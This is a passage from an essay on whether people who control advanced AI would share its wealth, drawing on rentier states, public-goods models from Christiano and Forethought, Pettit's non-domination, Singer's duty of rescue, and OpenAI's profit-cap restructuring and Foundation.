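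The main obstacle to sharing Covid vaccines in early 2021 was limited supply, not money. Giving doses away would have cost a government very little, but it was a large sacrifice because its own citizens would have waited longer while people around them were dying. This reason for keeping doses was much weaker by late 2021, when most adults in rich countries had already had two, yet governments still put boosters at home ahead of first doses abroad.

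COVAX eventually delivered nearly 2 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and its organisers estimate that it prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. In the first years of advanced AI, its controllers could face a shortage of computing power and robots like the earlier shortage of vaccines.

### Oil states that share and oil states that do not

Billionaires and elected governments depend on other people's work. Some rulers depend on it much less because they live off oil, which a few foreign engineers can pump. Political scientists call their countries rentier states, and these rulers are probably the closest historical parallel to a controller whose wealth comes from machines.

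Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor around 1970, both later had oil and gas income of a little over $8,000 per person a year, and both had the same autocrat in power for decades. Oman's Sultan Qaboos built clinics and schools, and child deaths there fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, which was above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Basic health care in a poor country costs on the order of $100 a person, just over 1% of either country's oil and gas income per person. President Teodoro Obiang's circle kept most of Equatorial Guinea's money, and in 2017 a French court convicted his son of embezzling public money, which he had spent on a Paris mansion and sports cars.

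Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear rather than kindness. They argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a mass movement that could win over the poor. When Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, Marxist rebels backed by neighbouring South Yemen held much of the south. Obiang faced no comparable threat in Equatorial Guinea and had little to gain from buying the loyalty of the poor. In 2011, fear of the uprisings spreading across the Arab world led King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia to announce about $130 billion in new benefits. That was nearly a fifth of the country's yearly output, far more than people usually give out of generosity.

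Norway shares its oil wealth because it was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969. Its politicians needed votes, and its courts and civil service were strong enough to stop them from taking the money. Parliament put the income into a public fund now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and limits how much of it the government can spend each year. Norway also gave about 1% of its national income in foreign aid in 2024, a larger share than any other country.

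Alaska has paid each resident an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The state had first planned to pay longer-term residents more. Newcomers got an equal share because a couple who had recently moved there sued and the US Supreme Court, which could overrule the state, found the plan unconstitutional.

Citizenship rules in the Gulf monarchies do the opposite. Qatar offers its citizens free health care and education, secure government jobs and help with housing, but only about one resident in ten is a citizen. Migrant workers, who built much of the country and do most of its work, receive almost none of this. Kuwait has gone further. Since its emir dissolved parliament in 2024, it has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and many of them lost state jobs and benefits as a result.

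Qatar is still the best case for the hopeful argument, because its ruling family has made its citizens among the richest people in the world despite facing little threat from them. But the family shares with a few hundred thousand people, many from tribes it has known for generations. This looks more like the loyalty to insiders described earlier than concern for everyone.

### The intelligence curse

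The "resource curse" is economists' name for the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow slowly and govern badly. Some writers on AI predict an "intelligence curse", in which advanced AI would do to every country what oil has done to the worst rentier states.

They build on the earlier objection that states share wealth partly because they need educated workers. Once AI did the work, governments would depend on taxes from a few AI companies and their largest customers, much as Equatorial Guinea depends on oil. This would be a drastic change, since corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Such a government would have little reason to pay for schools, and people without incomes would have little power to demand them.

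Its proponents think AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, and cleaner energy is replacing it, so even autocrats have a reason to educate their people for other work. AI would keep improving, and its owners would never need anyone else's labour again.

AI may turn out to be less like oil than the argument assumes. A country cannot choose whether it has oil, but many countries could buy or build AI, and competition might spread the gains. Political scientists also disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) traced countries back as far as 1800 and found no sign that oil made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) re-examined the same data and found that oil did make countries less democratic, but only after the 1970s, when governments took over the oil industry from foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, the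 damage comes from rulers controlling the income directly, which concentrated control of AI would also involve.

Pensions are a stronger objection. Rich democracies spend about 8% of GDP on public pensions for people who mostly no longer work. Retired people vote, and many younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. So people can keep a large share of a country's income without working, as long as they keep political power.

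The intelligence curse is therefore most likely where people lose that power along with their jobs. Oil rulers have seldom been as safe as a controller with an automated army would be, since even Obiang needs soldiers and the Saudi king had to worry about protests. Norway, by contrast, already had its safeguards when the oil money began to arrive.

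## One controller or many

Several million voters decide what happens to Norway's oil money, while one president's circle has kept most of Equatorial Guinea's. This suggests that people are more likely to be helped when power is widely shared, but the two countries differ in many other ways. Economists have a more general argument about how the number of people in charge matters, which starts with people who want the poor to be helped but give them nothing.

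### Waiting for others to give

A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty. If poverty ends, everyone who wanted that is equally pleased, whether or not they gave money. Each of them therefore does best by keeping their money while others give, which economists call free-riding. If they all do this, poverty continues, although they would all have paid a share to end it.

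Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, made this argument despite his distrust of government spending. He thought people might be "willing to contribute to the relief of poverty, provided everyone else did". Neighbours can shame each other into giving in a small community but not in a large one, so he accepted, with regret, that the state might have to tax people for a purpose most of them shared. He also warned that a majority could use the same power to take money from an unwilling minority, and he saw no protection against this except voters' self-restraint.

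Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, turned the idea into a theory of taxation. Mutt earns $10,000 and Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. Mutt gains by giving Jeff money until he values the next dollar as much in Jeff's pocket as in his own. If they were the only two people, he would probably give it voluntarily. But if there are thousands of people like Mutt, each waits for the others to give, and a tax on all of them can leave every one of them better off, as well as Jeff.

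A lone controller of advanced AI, like the single Mutt, could not leave helping to somebody else, so what he gave would reflect any concern he had for others.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an example with more people in *Moral public goods* (2020). A kingdom has a million peasants and a thousand nobles, and each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Each noble cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together, so a single peasant counts for a millionth as much to him as he does himself. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. Giving a peasant a dollar is therefore worth only one cent to the noble (10,000/1,000,000 of a dollar), so he keeps it. But a tax of a dollar on every noble brings the peasants $1,000, which each noble values as much as $10 for himself. All the nobles would vote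 for the tax, and would keep raising it until their total income was about equal to the peasants' total income.

Suppose that one king has all the nobles' income and cares about others as much as each noble does. A dollar does 10 million times as much good for a peasant as for him, so he values giving it away as much as having $10 more for himself. He gives without any tax, and gives the same total as nobles who tax themselves. The peasants do equally well under the king or under nobles who can tax each other, and worst under nobles who can't.

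The king cares as much about the peasants together as about himself, so his concern is not slight. When many people share the cost, much weaker concern may be enough. Waldmann (2007), in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution*, argues that redistribution can benefit everyone even if people value a stranger's well-being at only 0.00001 times their own.

Christiano doubts that people weigh benefits this strictly. If they did, someone who gives a little now would become radically more generous after gaining great power, as the hopeful argument predicts. He thinks giving to the poor is more like chipping in for a local park, where people do their part in a joint project. If so, we can infer less from their giving about how a lone controller would act, since that controller would have nobody to chip in with.

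A commenter on Christiano's essay tested the theory against foreign aid. The countries that give the largest share of their income are mostly small, such as Norway, Sweden and Luxembourg. The theory predicts the opposite, because a large country can do more about world poverty by itself and so should free-ride less. Christiano agreed that Americans don't want to spend much on aid, but he thought the weakness of international agreements proved little, because countries rarely cooperate well on anything.

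### Ten billion people with $10,000 each

The lone controller in Forethought's model spends $400 of his $100 trillion on basic goods, the rest on private projects and nothing on the shared good that everybody values. Forethought also divides the $100 trillion equally among 10 billion people with the same wants. If they act separately, each spends $400 of their $10,000 on basic goods and the rest on private projects. A dollar spent on the shared good still adds only 5 × 10⁻¹² to the buyer's utility, compared with 0.025 for a dollar spent on private projects.

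Suppose instead that they can agree to a tax that everyone must pay. Raising the tax by a dollar per person then adds $10 billion of spending on the shared good, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person's utility. That is twice what a dollar spent on private projects adds, so everyone wants the tax to replace those projects entirely. Basic goods add more than 0.05 per dollar only up to $100, so each person keeps $100 and pays $9,900. The table shows each person's utility, calculated with the model's formula.

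| | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person, if nobody coordinates | $400 | $9,600 | nothing | 260 |
| Each person, if everyone pays the tax | $100 | nothing | $9,900 | 505 |
| One person who evades the tax while everyone else pays | $400 | $9,600 | nothing | 755 |

Everyone prefers the tax to no tax but would most like to be the only person who doesn't pay it, so a voluntary scheme tends to collapse.

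In this example nobody is poor, because everyone already owns an equal share. Dividing AI's wealth among all of humanity would provide most of the help that, in the hopeful argument, comes from generosity. But that argument is about a limited number of controllers and the billions of people who depend on them.

### How much each controller must care

Suppose there are *N* controllers with linear preferences. Each has the utility function

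*u* = *x* + *my*

where *x* is what he spends on his own projects, *y* is what all the controllers together spend on help, and *m* is the value he puts on a dollar of help compared with a dollar for himself. If he gives a dollar alone, he loses 1 and gains *m*, so he refuses whenever *m* is below 1. If all *N* controllers give a dollar each, he still loses 1, but he gains *mN*. He votes for the tax only if *mN* ≥ 1, which means *N* ≥ 1/*m*.

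Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) guesses that *m* lies between one millionth and 1, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. The last column of the table shows what this guess implies.

| Controllers | Least each must value a dollar of help | Chance that they value it enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 0% |
| 10 | 10 cents | 17% |
| 100 | 1 cent | 33% |
| 10,000 | a hundredth of a cent | 67% |
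| 1,000,000 | a ten-thousandth of a cent | 100% |

Going from one controller to ten raises the chance by as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The chance reaches 100% in the last row only because the guessed range ends there. Forethought doubts that *m* could be much smaller than a millionth, because a concern that weak would hardly differ from no concern. Yet in the model with 10 billion people, *m* is one five-billionth, and four billion of those people would fund nothing even if they coordinated perfectly.

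The controllers must also be able to make each other pay. Forethought had hoped that superintelligent AI would let people do this through voluntary contracts, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses. If it needs only 90% of people to sign, each person can hope to be among the 10% who benefit without paying. Suppose 100 million people each value a dollar of the shared good at a thousandth of a cent. If 90% of them signed a contract to pay $1 each, every signer would get benefits worth $900, but the chance that enough people sign is 0.001%. If they valued the shared good a hundred times as much, the chance would be 99%.

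Forethought therefore prefers governments that can tax people, although this forces some to pay for things they don't value. Peer pressure might work instead in a group of hundreds or perhaps a few thousand.

There is also an unusual argument, called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, that a lone controller could benefit from cooperation. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many distant beings who reason as he does, and his choice would be evidence about theirs. If he funded what they all value, he would learn that many of them had probably done the same. He could not free-ride, because his refusal would suggest that they had refused too. The argument would apply however few people held power on Earth, but only to a controller who accepted a disputed theory of rational choice and thought his decisions were closely enough linked to those of the distant beings, and few people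 now meet both conditions.

### When more controllers make no difference or do harm

If every controller gives a fixed share of their wealth, the total given doesn't depend on how many controllers there are or whether they coordinate. If everyone gives 1%, $100 trillion of wealth provides $1 trillion of help whether one person or a million people own it. Forethought points out that such a giver values his own contribution, not the total, so help is no longer really a public good for him. Christiano's nobles cared about the total, which is why a tax changed what they were willing to pay.

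If private wants fade as people get richer, one controller can give more than many who act separately. Suppose each controller's utility is √*x* + 0.1√*g*, where *g* is the total that all of them spend on help. Forethought's formulas then give these results for $100 trillion and 10 billion other people:

| Who holds the $100 trillion | Share spent on help | Each other person gets |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1% | $99 |
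| 100 controllers who decide separately | 0.01% | $1 |
| 100 controllers who tax themselves | 50% | $5,000 |

Each separate controller is content once total help reaches 1% of what he has left, and he has only a hundredth of the fortune. Everyone else therefore gets $98 less than they would from a single controller if the separate controllers cannot coordinate, but thousands of dollars more if they can.

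If controllers want only a limited amount for themselves, one controller may give more than even a coordinated group would. Suppose the fortune is $100 trillion and each controller wants to keep $1 trillion. One controller would give away $99 trillion, ten would give away $90 trillion, and a hundred would give nothing. A tax would lead the hundred to give only if each valued a dollar of help at more than a cent of his own spending, since each would give up one cent for every dollar the group gave. But few people want a trillion dollars. In a survey by Bain and Bongiorno, most people in most countries chose $10 million or less, and 10,000 controllers who each kept $10 million would use up only 0.1% of the fortune. A single controller would therefore give only slightly more than a group unless each controller wanted an enormous sum.

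People who coordinate may also fund something narrower than help for everyone. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a dollar for his own projects at 1, a dollar for his nation at 0.01, and a dollar for what everybody values at 0.0001. He would value the result at 10 million if a billion compatriots each gave a dollar to the nation, but at only 1 million if all 10 billion people each gave a dollar to what everybody values. He therefore prefers the national project, and foreigners get nothing from it.

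Adding a few people can break up a wider agreement. Suppose ten controllers from ten countries each value a dollar spent on their own nation at 80 cents and a dollar spent on humanity at 11 cents. If each puts a dollar into a universal project, each gets $1.10 of value, so they all agree to fund it. If an eleventh controller then joins from one of those countries, the two compatriots can get $1.60 each from a national project, against $1.21 from the universal one, so they leave. The universal project is now worth only 99 cents per dollar to the remaining nine, and it collapses. Forethought illustrates the same danger with two people from each of ten nations, but on its figures the universal project would be worth $2.20 to each person and would survive. The danger arises when one nation gains more seats than the others.

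### Estimates of how many people should share control

*The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. That is far more people than sit on a company board, and far fewer than the two billion who, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, live in electoral democracies today. The estimate combines the argument about public goods with three others.

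A larger group of powerholders is more likely to include someone strongly altruistic. Forethought imagines people bidding for resources in space after AI has transformed the economy. Most want a pleasant life in this galaxy and don't care about distant ones, so those stay cheap. A rare altruist would buy them and fill them with flourishing societies. Rare rivals would want them for something else, such as making copies of themselves, and the two groups would split them. If altruists and rivals are each one in 10,000 people, the altruists' expected share of the distant galaxies is about 0.1% with ten powerholders, 9% with 1,000 and 43% with 10,000, levelling off at 50% in larger groups.

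A forum commenter notes that a small random group is more likely than a large one to include nobody with the right moral views, but also more likely to have an unusually high share of such people. Concentrating control therefore makes that share more variable without lowering its expected value. The variability is bad only if the first few altruists matter most, as they do in this model, where one altruist can buy as many distant galaxies as ten altruists could.

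Sharing power among more people could also improve their thinking. Courtiers and AI assistants who depend on a ruler are unlikely to argue hard with him, but an equal can. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from the first ten to a hundred people, provided they keep talking to each other. A larger group might also include a few people who defend rare moral views that the others would accept once they understood them, which gives some reason to have as many as 10,000 powerholders.

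However, a larger group is more likely to include someone who would ruin everything, for example by destroying much of the universe or threatening to. If one person in a million would do so, the chance of including at least one is 1% among 10,000 powerholders and 63% among a million. Forethought's "wild guess" is that the rate lies between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. Under that guess, adding people beyond about 10,000 does more harm than good. But Forethought thinks a single person probably could not do so much damage, because others would see the danger and prevent it.

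One forum writer thinks this danger is much greater and would rather have as few controllers as possible. He argues that if many people had AI able to invent new weapons, defenders could not anticipate every attack, and the most ruthless might win by striking early. Yet he prefers a small cooperative group to a single ruler, because averaging several people's wishes would make a horrible outcome less likely. His objection is much stronger against giving everyone an AI system that obeys them alone than against letting many people vote on what a single, well-guarded system does.

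All these numbers rest on guesses, as Forethought stresses. It puts the rate of strong altruists between one in four and one in a million. A group of 200 would get almost the full benefit if altruists and rivals were each one in 100, but a group of 10,000 would get about 1% of the possible value if each were one in a million. The model also assumes that the right morality values each extra unit of resources equally, and that powerholders can trade. It leaves out fairness and the bad character of people who seize power. Allowing for these, Forethought's best guess is that the ideal number is higher than its range.

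The range applies to a more ambitious question than whether everyone will live well. Distant galaxies matter a lot for the best possible future but not for feeding people on Earth. Suppose a basic income that gave everyone a good life cost 0.1% of what the controllers hold together. In a group of ten equals, one willing member could pay for it with 1% of their share. In a group of 50 they would need 5%, and in a group of 1,000 they would need everything they had. If one person in 20 would pay for it alone if nobody else helped, a group of ten would include such a person 40% of the time and a group of 50 would do so 92% of the time. A few dozen independent people could therefore make the basic income much more likely without having to agree on anything.

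### A small group of similar people

People who seize control together would probably not be independent of one another. They might be colleagues at an AI company, officials of one government, or a ruler and his closest advisers. Forethought considers this an especially serious problem for its estimates when the group is small. Twelve people with the same background, ideology and reason for seizing power give far fewer than twelve independent chances of including someone generous. They are also likely to make the same excuses for not helping, and to take each other's agreement as proof that they are right.

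Sharing the cost among several controllers also does little for strangers. Twelve controllers with linear preferences would fund help only if each valued a dollar of it at more than about 8 cents, which is much more than slight concern. Even then, they might prefer to fund their own cause. If each values a dollar for that cause at 50 cents and a dollar for strangers at 20 cents, a dollar they spend jointly is worth $6 to the group when it goes to the cause and $2.40 when it goes to strangers.

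Small groups do have an advantage, because their members can watch each other and don't need a tax office to check that everyone contributes. Twelve people who truly wanted to end poverty could easily agree to do it together. Forethought also thinks that two dissimilar groups holding power jointly, such as a company's staff and a government's officials, would reason better than either alone. But they would have to keep power balanced between them. Papazyan (2025), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, models how power in a group can stay equally shared, pass to a few members or end up with one. In one path to dictatorship, a member already outmatches the others, who can't catch up because gaining more power gets harder.

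## Help as a gift and help as a right

A controller or group of controllers might decide to give everyone a comfortable income. According to premise 7, the payments will continue, but that depends on who can stop the payments and what those people would lose by doing so.

Suppose a controller pays Elena $3,000 a month. The money could be a gift, a promise or an enforceable right.

| Elena's income is | Who can end it | What ending it costs them |
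|---|---|---|
| A gift | The controller | Nothing |
| A promise | The controller | Some trust, and perhaps damages if a court treats the promise as a contract |
| An enforceable right | Only people with the power to change the law | Lost votes, or a long fight in parliament and the courts |

A right is only as strong as people's ability to enforce it against whoever pays. Under concentrated control, nobody could force the controller to pay, so even if he wrote Elena's income into a constitution, it would only be a promise. He could make the promise stronger by ordering his AI systems to keep paying and to ignore any later order to stop. That would protect Elena if he changed his mind, but she would have to trust that he had left himself no way to cancel the order.

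Even in a democracy, people can have less of a right to help than they think. When low oil prices left Alaska short of money in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the funding for the state's yearly dividend. State law set a formula for the payment, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature had to approve the money every year and that the governor could veto it. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature declined to fund them. Alaskans still got a dividend each year, partly because politicians feared losing votes if they abolished it.

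### How sincere help can end

A controller may change his mind about helping. In 2016 Priscilla Chan, who is married to Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, opened a free school for poor children in East Palo Alto, California. The couple's philanthropy paid for much of it. In 2025 the school announced that it would close the following year. Zuckerberg has since said that the couple's scientific work has had the most impact and that they want to concentrate on it. They may be right, since a cure for a disease could help far more people than a school. They also offered the local community $50 million to ease the effects of the closure, but the parents had no say in the decision.

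Controllers also die or retire, and their successors may not share their concern for others. Even if each new controller were 90% likely to keep the payments going, the chance that the next ten would all do so would be only about 35%. A kind successor could restart payments that a cruel one had stopped, but that would be too late for anyone who had starved. If better medicine let a controller live for centuries, there would be fewer successions, but he would have more time to change his mind.

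Help can also end in a quarrel with the people who receive it. In the 1880s George Pullman, who made railway carriages, built a town near Chicago with parks, a library and better housing than most workers had. The company banned saloons and could evict a tenant at ten days' notice. The economist Richard Ely visited and called the town "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". During a depression in 1894, Pullman cut wages by about a quarter without lowering rents, and his workers went on strike. Four years later the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the town, but nobody could give a controller of advanced AI such an order.

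Some help comes with conditions. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into the American pension system from 1936. In 1956 the government deported him and stopped his pension because he had been a Communist in the 1930s. The US Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension by five votes to four, ruling that workers have no property right in their future benefits.

Pullman needed inspectors to enforce his rules. A controller could use AI systems to check whether billions of people obeyed him, so AI would make it cheaper to attach conditions to help as well as to provide it. He might begin with conditions that most people would accept, such as a ban on violence, and later add a ban on criticising him.

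### The kindly master

Even if none of this had happened and Elena had received her money every month for life, the philosopher Philip Pettit would still say she was not free. In *Republicanism* (1997) he imagines a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave can do so only as long as his master permits it, so Pettit thinks it is absurd to call him about as free as anyone else. Yet that conclusion follows from the common view that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them.

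Pettit therefore defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make, meaning that he need not take any account of the other's interests or opinions. A master dominates the people under him even if he never interferes with them. A tax collector interferes with nearly everyone, but he doesn't dominate people who control the law he applies. By this definition, a controller whom nobody could overrule would dominate everyone on Earth, however generous he was.

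One objection is that people who have plenty of money and are left alone lose very little. Many poor people would rather have a comfortable income from a kind ruler than a vote in a country that leaves them hungry, and Pettit's definition gives them no reason to choose otherwise. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object more precisely that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If a master is very unlikely to interfere, his slave loses little freedom, and if he may well interfere, the ordinary view already explains what is wrong.

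One of Pettit's replies is that dependence changes how people behave. Someone who depends on another person's goodwill watches that person's moods, flatters them and avoids saying anything that might annoy them. Elena might never criticise the controller, though he had never punished anyone for it. Pettit suggests that free people should be able to look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

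Pettit's other reply builds on an argument by Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of freedom as non-interference. Berlin held that a prisoner cannot become free by giving up the wish to leave his cell, or else people could free themselves just by wanting less. Pettit adds that a prisoner cannot become free by charming the guard into unlocking the door, because the guard can lock it again. Carter and Kramer answer that the ordinary view can explain this too. A prisoner who has to flatter the guard cannot both leave and speak his mind, so he has lost an option even if the door is open.

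Pettit still disagrees with Carter and Kramer about a master who would certainly never interfere and would not mind anything his slave said. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree, while Carter and Kramer think he has lost almost nothing. Carter and Kramer's view seems more plausible in that extreme case, but people under a real controller can take little comfort from it, since nobody could be certain what he or his successors would do.

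Thomas Simpson raises a different problem in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). In a democracy, enough citizens could band together and oppress the rest, so by Pettit's definition nobody may ever be free of domination. But millions of people would first have to persuade each other and organise, which would give others time to resist. A controller with an obedient automated army could oppress people without that delay.

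### The duty of easy rescue

If helping is a moral duty, a controller who respected morality might never stop helping. Peter Singer made the classic case for such a duty in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in and save the child, even if his clothes get muddy. Singer's principle is that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Distance makes no moral difference in his view, so people in rich countries ought to send money to prevent famine abroad. He also defends a stronger version, under which we must keep giving until giving more would sacrifice something comparably important.

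Peter Unger, in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), compares two cases. In one, a driver refuses to take a wounded man to hospital because the blood would do $5,000 of damage to the seats of his vintage car. In the other, a man throws away a charity's letter asking for $100 to save children's lives. Most people condemn the driver but not the second man, although donating would have done more good at a fiftieth of the cost. Unger thinks people react this way because of features that don't matter morally, such as how visible the victim is.

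Critics usually reply that Singer asks too much, because there is always another child to help and many small gifts can add up to everything a person has. Garrett Cullity, in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), argues that morality leaves people room for friendships and personal projects. A controller of advanced AI could hardly use this defence if he could provide for everyone with 0.1% of what he held, so his duty to help would be about as strong as such a duty can get.

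Even a strong duty to help Elena might not give her a right to that help. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's hand can save her life. If he had only to cross the room, it would be indecent of him to refuse, but she denies that this gives her a right to his touch. If it did, she would lose the right when he was further away, and she finds it shocking that rights could fade as they get harder to honour. Joel Feinberg disagreed and thought a person in danger has a right to an easy rescue. If Thomson is right, the ease of helping explains why a controller ought to help but gives nobody a right to that help.

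Consistent with Thomson's view, most American states impose no general duty to rescue strangers. German courts can imprison a bystander for up to a year if he fails to help in an emergency when he could reasonably have done so. That law works because police and courts can punish the bystander.

People who accept a duty often fail to act on it. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building to give a short talk, and each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing, on the way. Of the students who had plenty of time, 63% offered help, but only 10% of those who were late did. Students who were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan were not significantly more likely to help. The study had only 40 students, so the percentages are rough.

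Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed American professors and found that ethicists held stricter views than others about eating meat and giving to charity, but did not clearly behave better on any issue. Arguments can have some effect, though. In a later study by Schwitzgebel, Singer and Bradford Cokelet, students who had discussed the ethics of eating meat bought it in 45% of their larger campus meals, down from 52% before. Students who had discussed charity instead stayed at 52%. A seven-point change is useful among thousands of students, but with a lone controller the outcome would depend on whether he was one of the few people an argument moves.

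### OpenAI's profit cap

Some people who might control advanced AI have already promised to share what it earns. The best-known promise came from OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015. Four years later it decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing, far more than donors would give. OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, controlled by the nonprofit, with limits on how much investors and employees could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Everything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. It also warned that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes".

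In an online debate about whether the controllers of AI would share, one commenter said that AI companies could already promise all their profits to the public and had not done so. Another replied that OpenAI's profit cap effectively did this. A third predicted that companies would talk about sharing for a few years and then stop mentioning it, because no higher authority could hold them to their word.

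OpenAI may have loosened its profit cap before dropping it. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”* cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times after ten years and 9,500 times after 25.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace the profit caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would own shares and run charitable projects, while the company controlled its own business. OpenAI (2024) explained that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but that rivals were now investing hundreds of billions and investors at this scale wanted conventional equity. Critics objected in an open letter from the campaign Not For Private Gain. The letter quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said in 2020 that if the company succeeded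 it might capture all the future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have."

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities on the public's behalf, then held talks with OpenAI. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but that it would still remove the caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also wrote that supplying everyone with AI might eventually take trillions of dollars.

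Altman has a point, because competition drives down profits, and a cap on enormous profits matters little if nobody makes them. But in that case, keeping the cap would have cost investors little. Some investors may have disliked its complexity, as OpenAI suggested, and others may have thought that profits could exceed it. If one company did come to dominate, the cap would matter most, but by then nobody could bring it back.

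OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, got 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation will also get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The table compares the Foundation's 26% with what it might have received under the cap. Nobody has published the combined caps, so the table assumes investors and employees would have taken the first $1 trillion. It leaves out the extra shares.

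| Total OpenAI pays to its owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better with shares than under the cap until the total reaches about $1.35 trillion, and worse beyond that. It also gets money sooner, as its board chair, Bret Taylor, points out in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). But the hopeful argument is about extreme wealth, where the change costs the public most. At $100 trillion, the nonprofit would have had $9,900 for each of 10 billion people under the cap, and now it would have $2,600.

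The commenter who predicted that companies would quietly forget their promises was partly wrong. OpenAI announced the change publicly, and two public officials won concessions. Not For Private Gain quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promising to keep "a close eye on OpenAI". Ordinary people could not have enforced the promise themselves. Even Elon Musk, an early donor who sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, could not persuade a federal judge in March 2025 to halt the restructuring before trial.

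### What the OpenAI Foundation does with its stake

The Foundation has the formal power to appoint all the company's directors and replace them at any time. But at the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. One of the seven was due to leave the company's board within a year.

In November 2023 an earlier board of the nonprofit used such power to dismiss Altman, but he was back within days after nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* warns of "amoral drift", in which companies founded for a public purpose gradually abandon it. It argues that AI companies are especially exposed because they depend on scarce talent and on the resources of big technology firms, so limiting shareholders' influence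 is not enough.

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is about 0.025% of its assets, a smaller share than Musk has given away. The comparison is harsh on the Foundation because it began the year with about $14 million and got its shares only in October. It also has to sell shares or borrow against them before it can spend their value.

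Its spending has since risen sharply. In March 2026 the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on curing diseases, jobs, AI safety and community programmes (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). By December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. A billion dollars is about 0.6% of its assets. American law makes private foundations pay out roughly 5% a year, which would be about $8 billion for the Foundation. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that the Foundation is exempt because it counts as a public charity. Taylor has also committed the Foundation to spending $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks, without setting a deadline.

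The OpenAI Foundation has so far leaned towards recipients in its own country. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits in 35 American states and Washington, D.C., to spend as they saw fit. Another programme supports AI forecasting for small farmers, and much of the foundation's medical research could benefit people everywhere. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, whose essay on moral public goods appeared in the last section, joined the board.

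Critics still doubt the Foundation's independence. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition Eyes on OpenAI, who asks whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. If the sale goes ahead, the answer may become clearer, because the Foundation could raise cash more easily and a low rate of giving would be harder to excuse.

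### What other founders have promised

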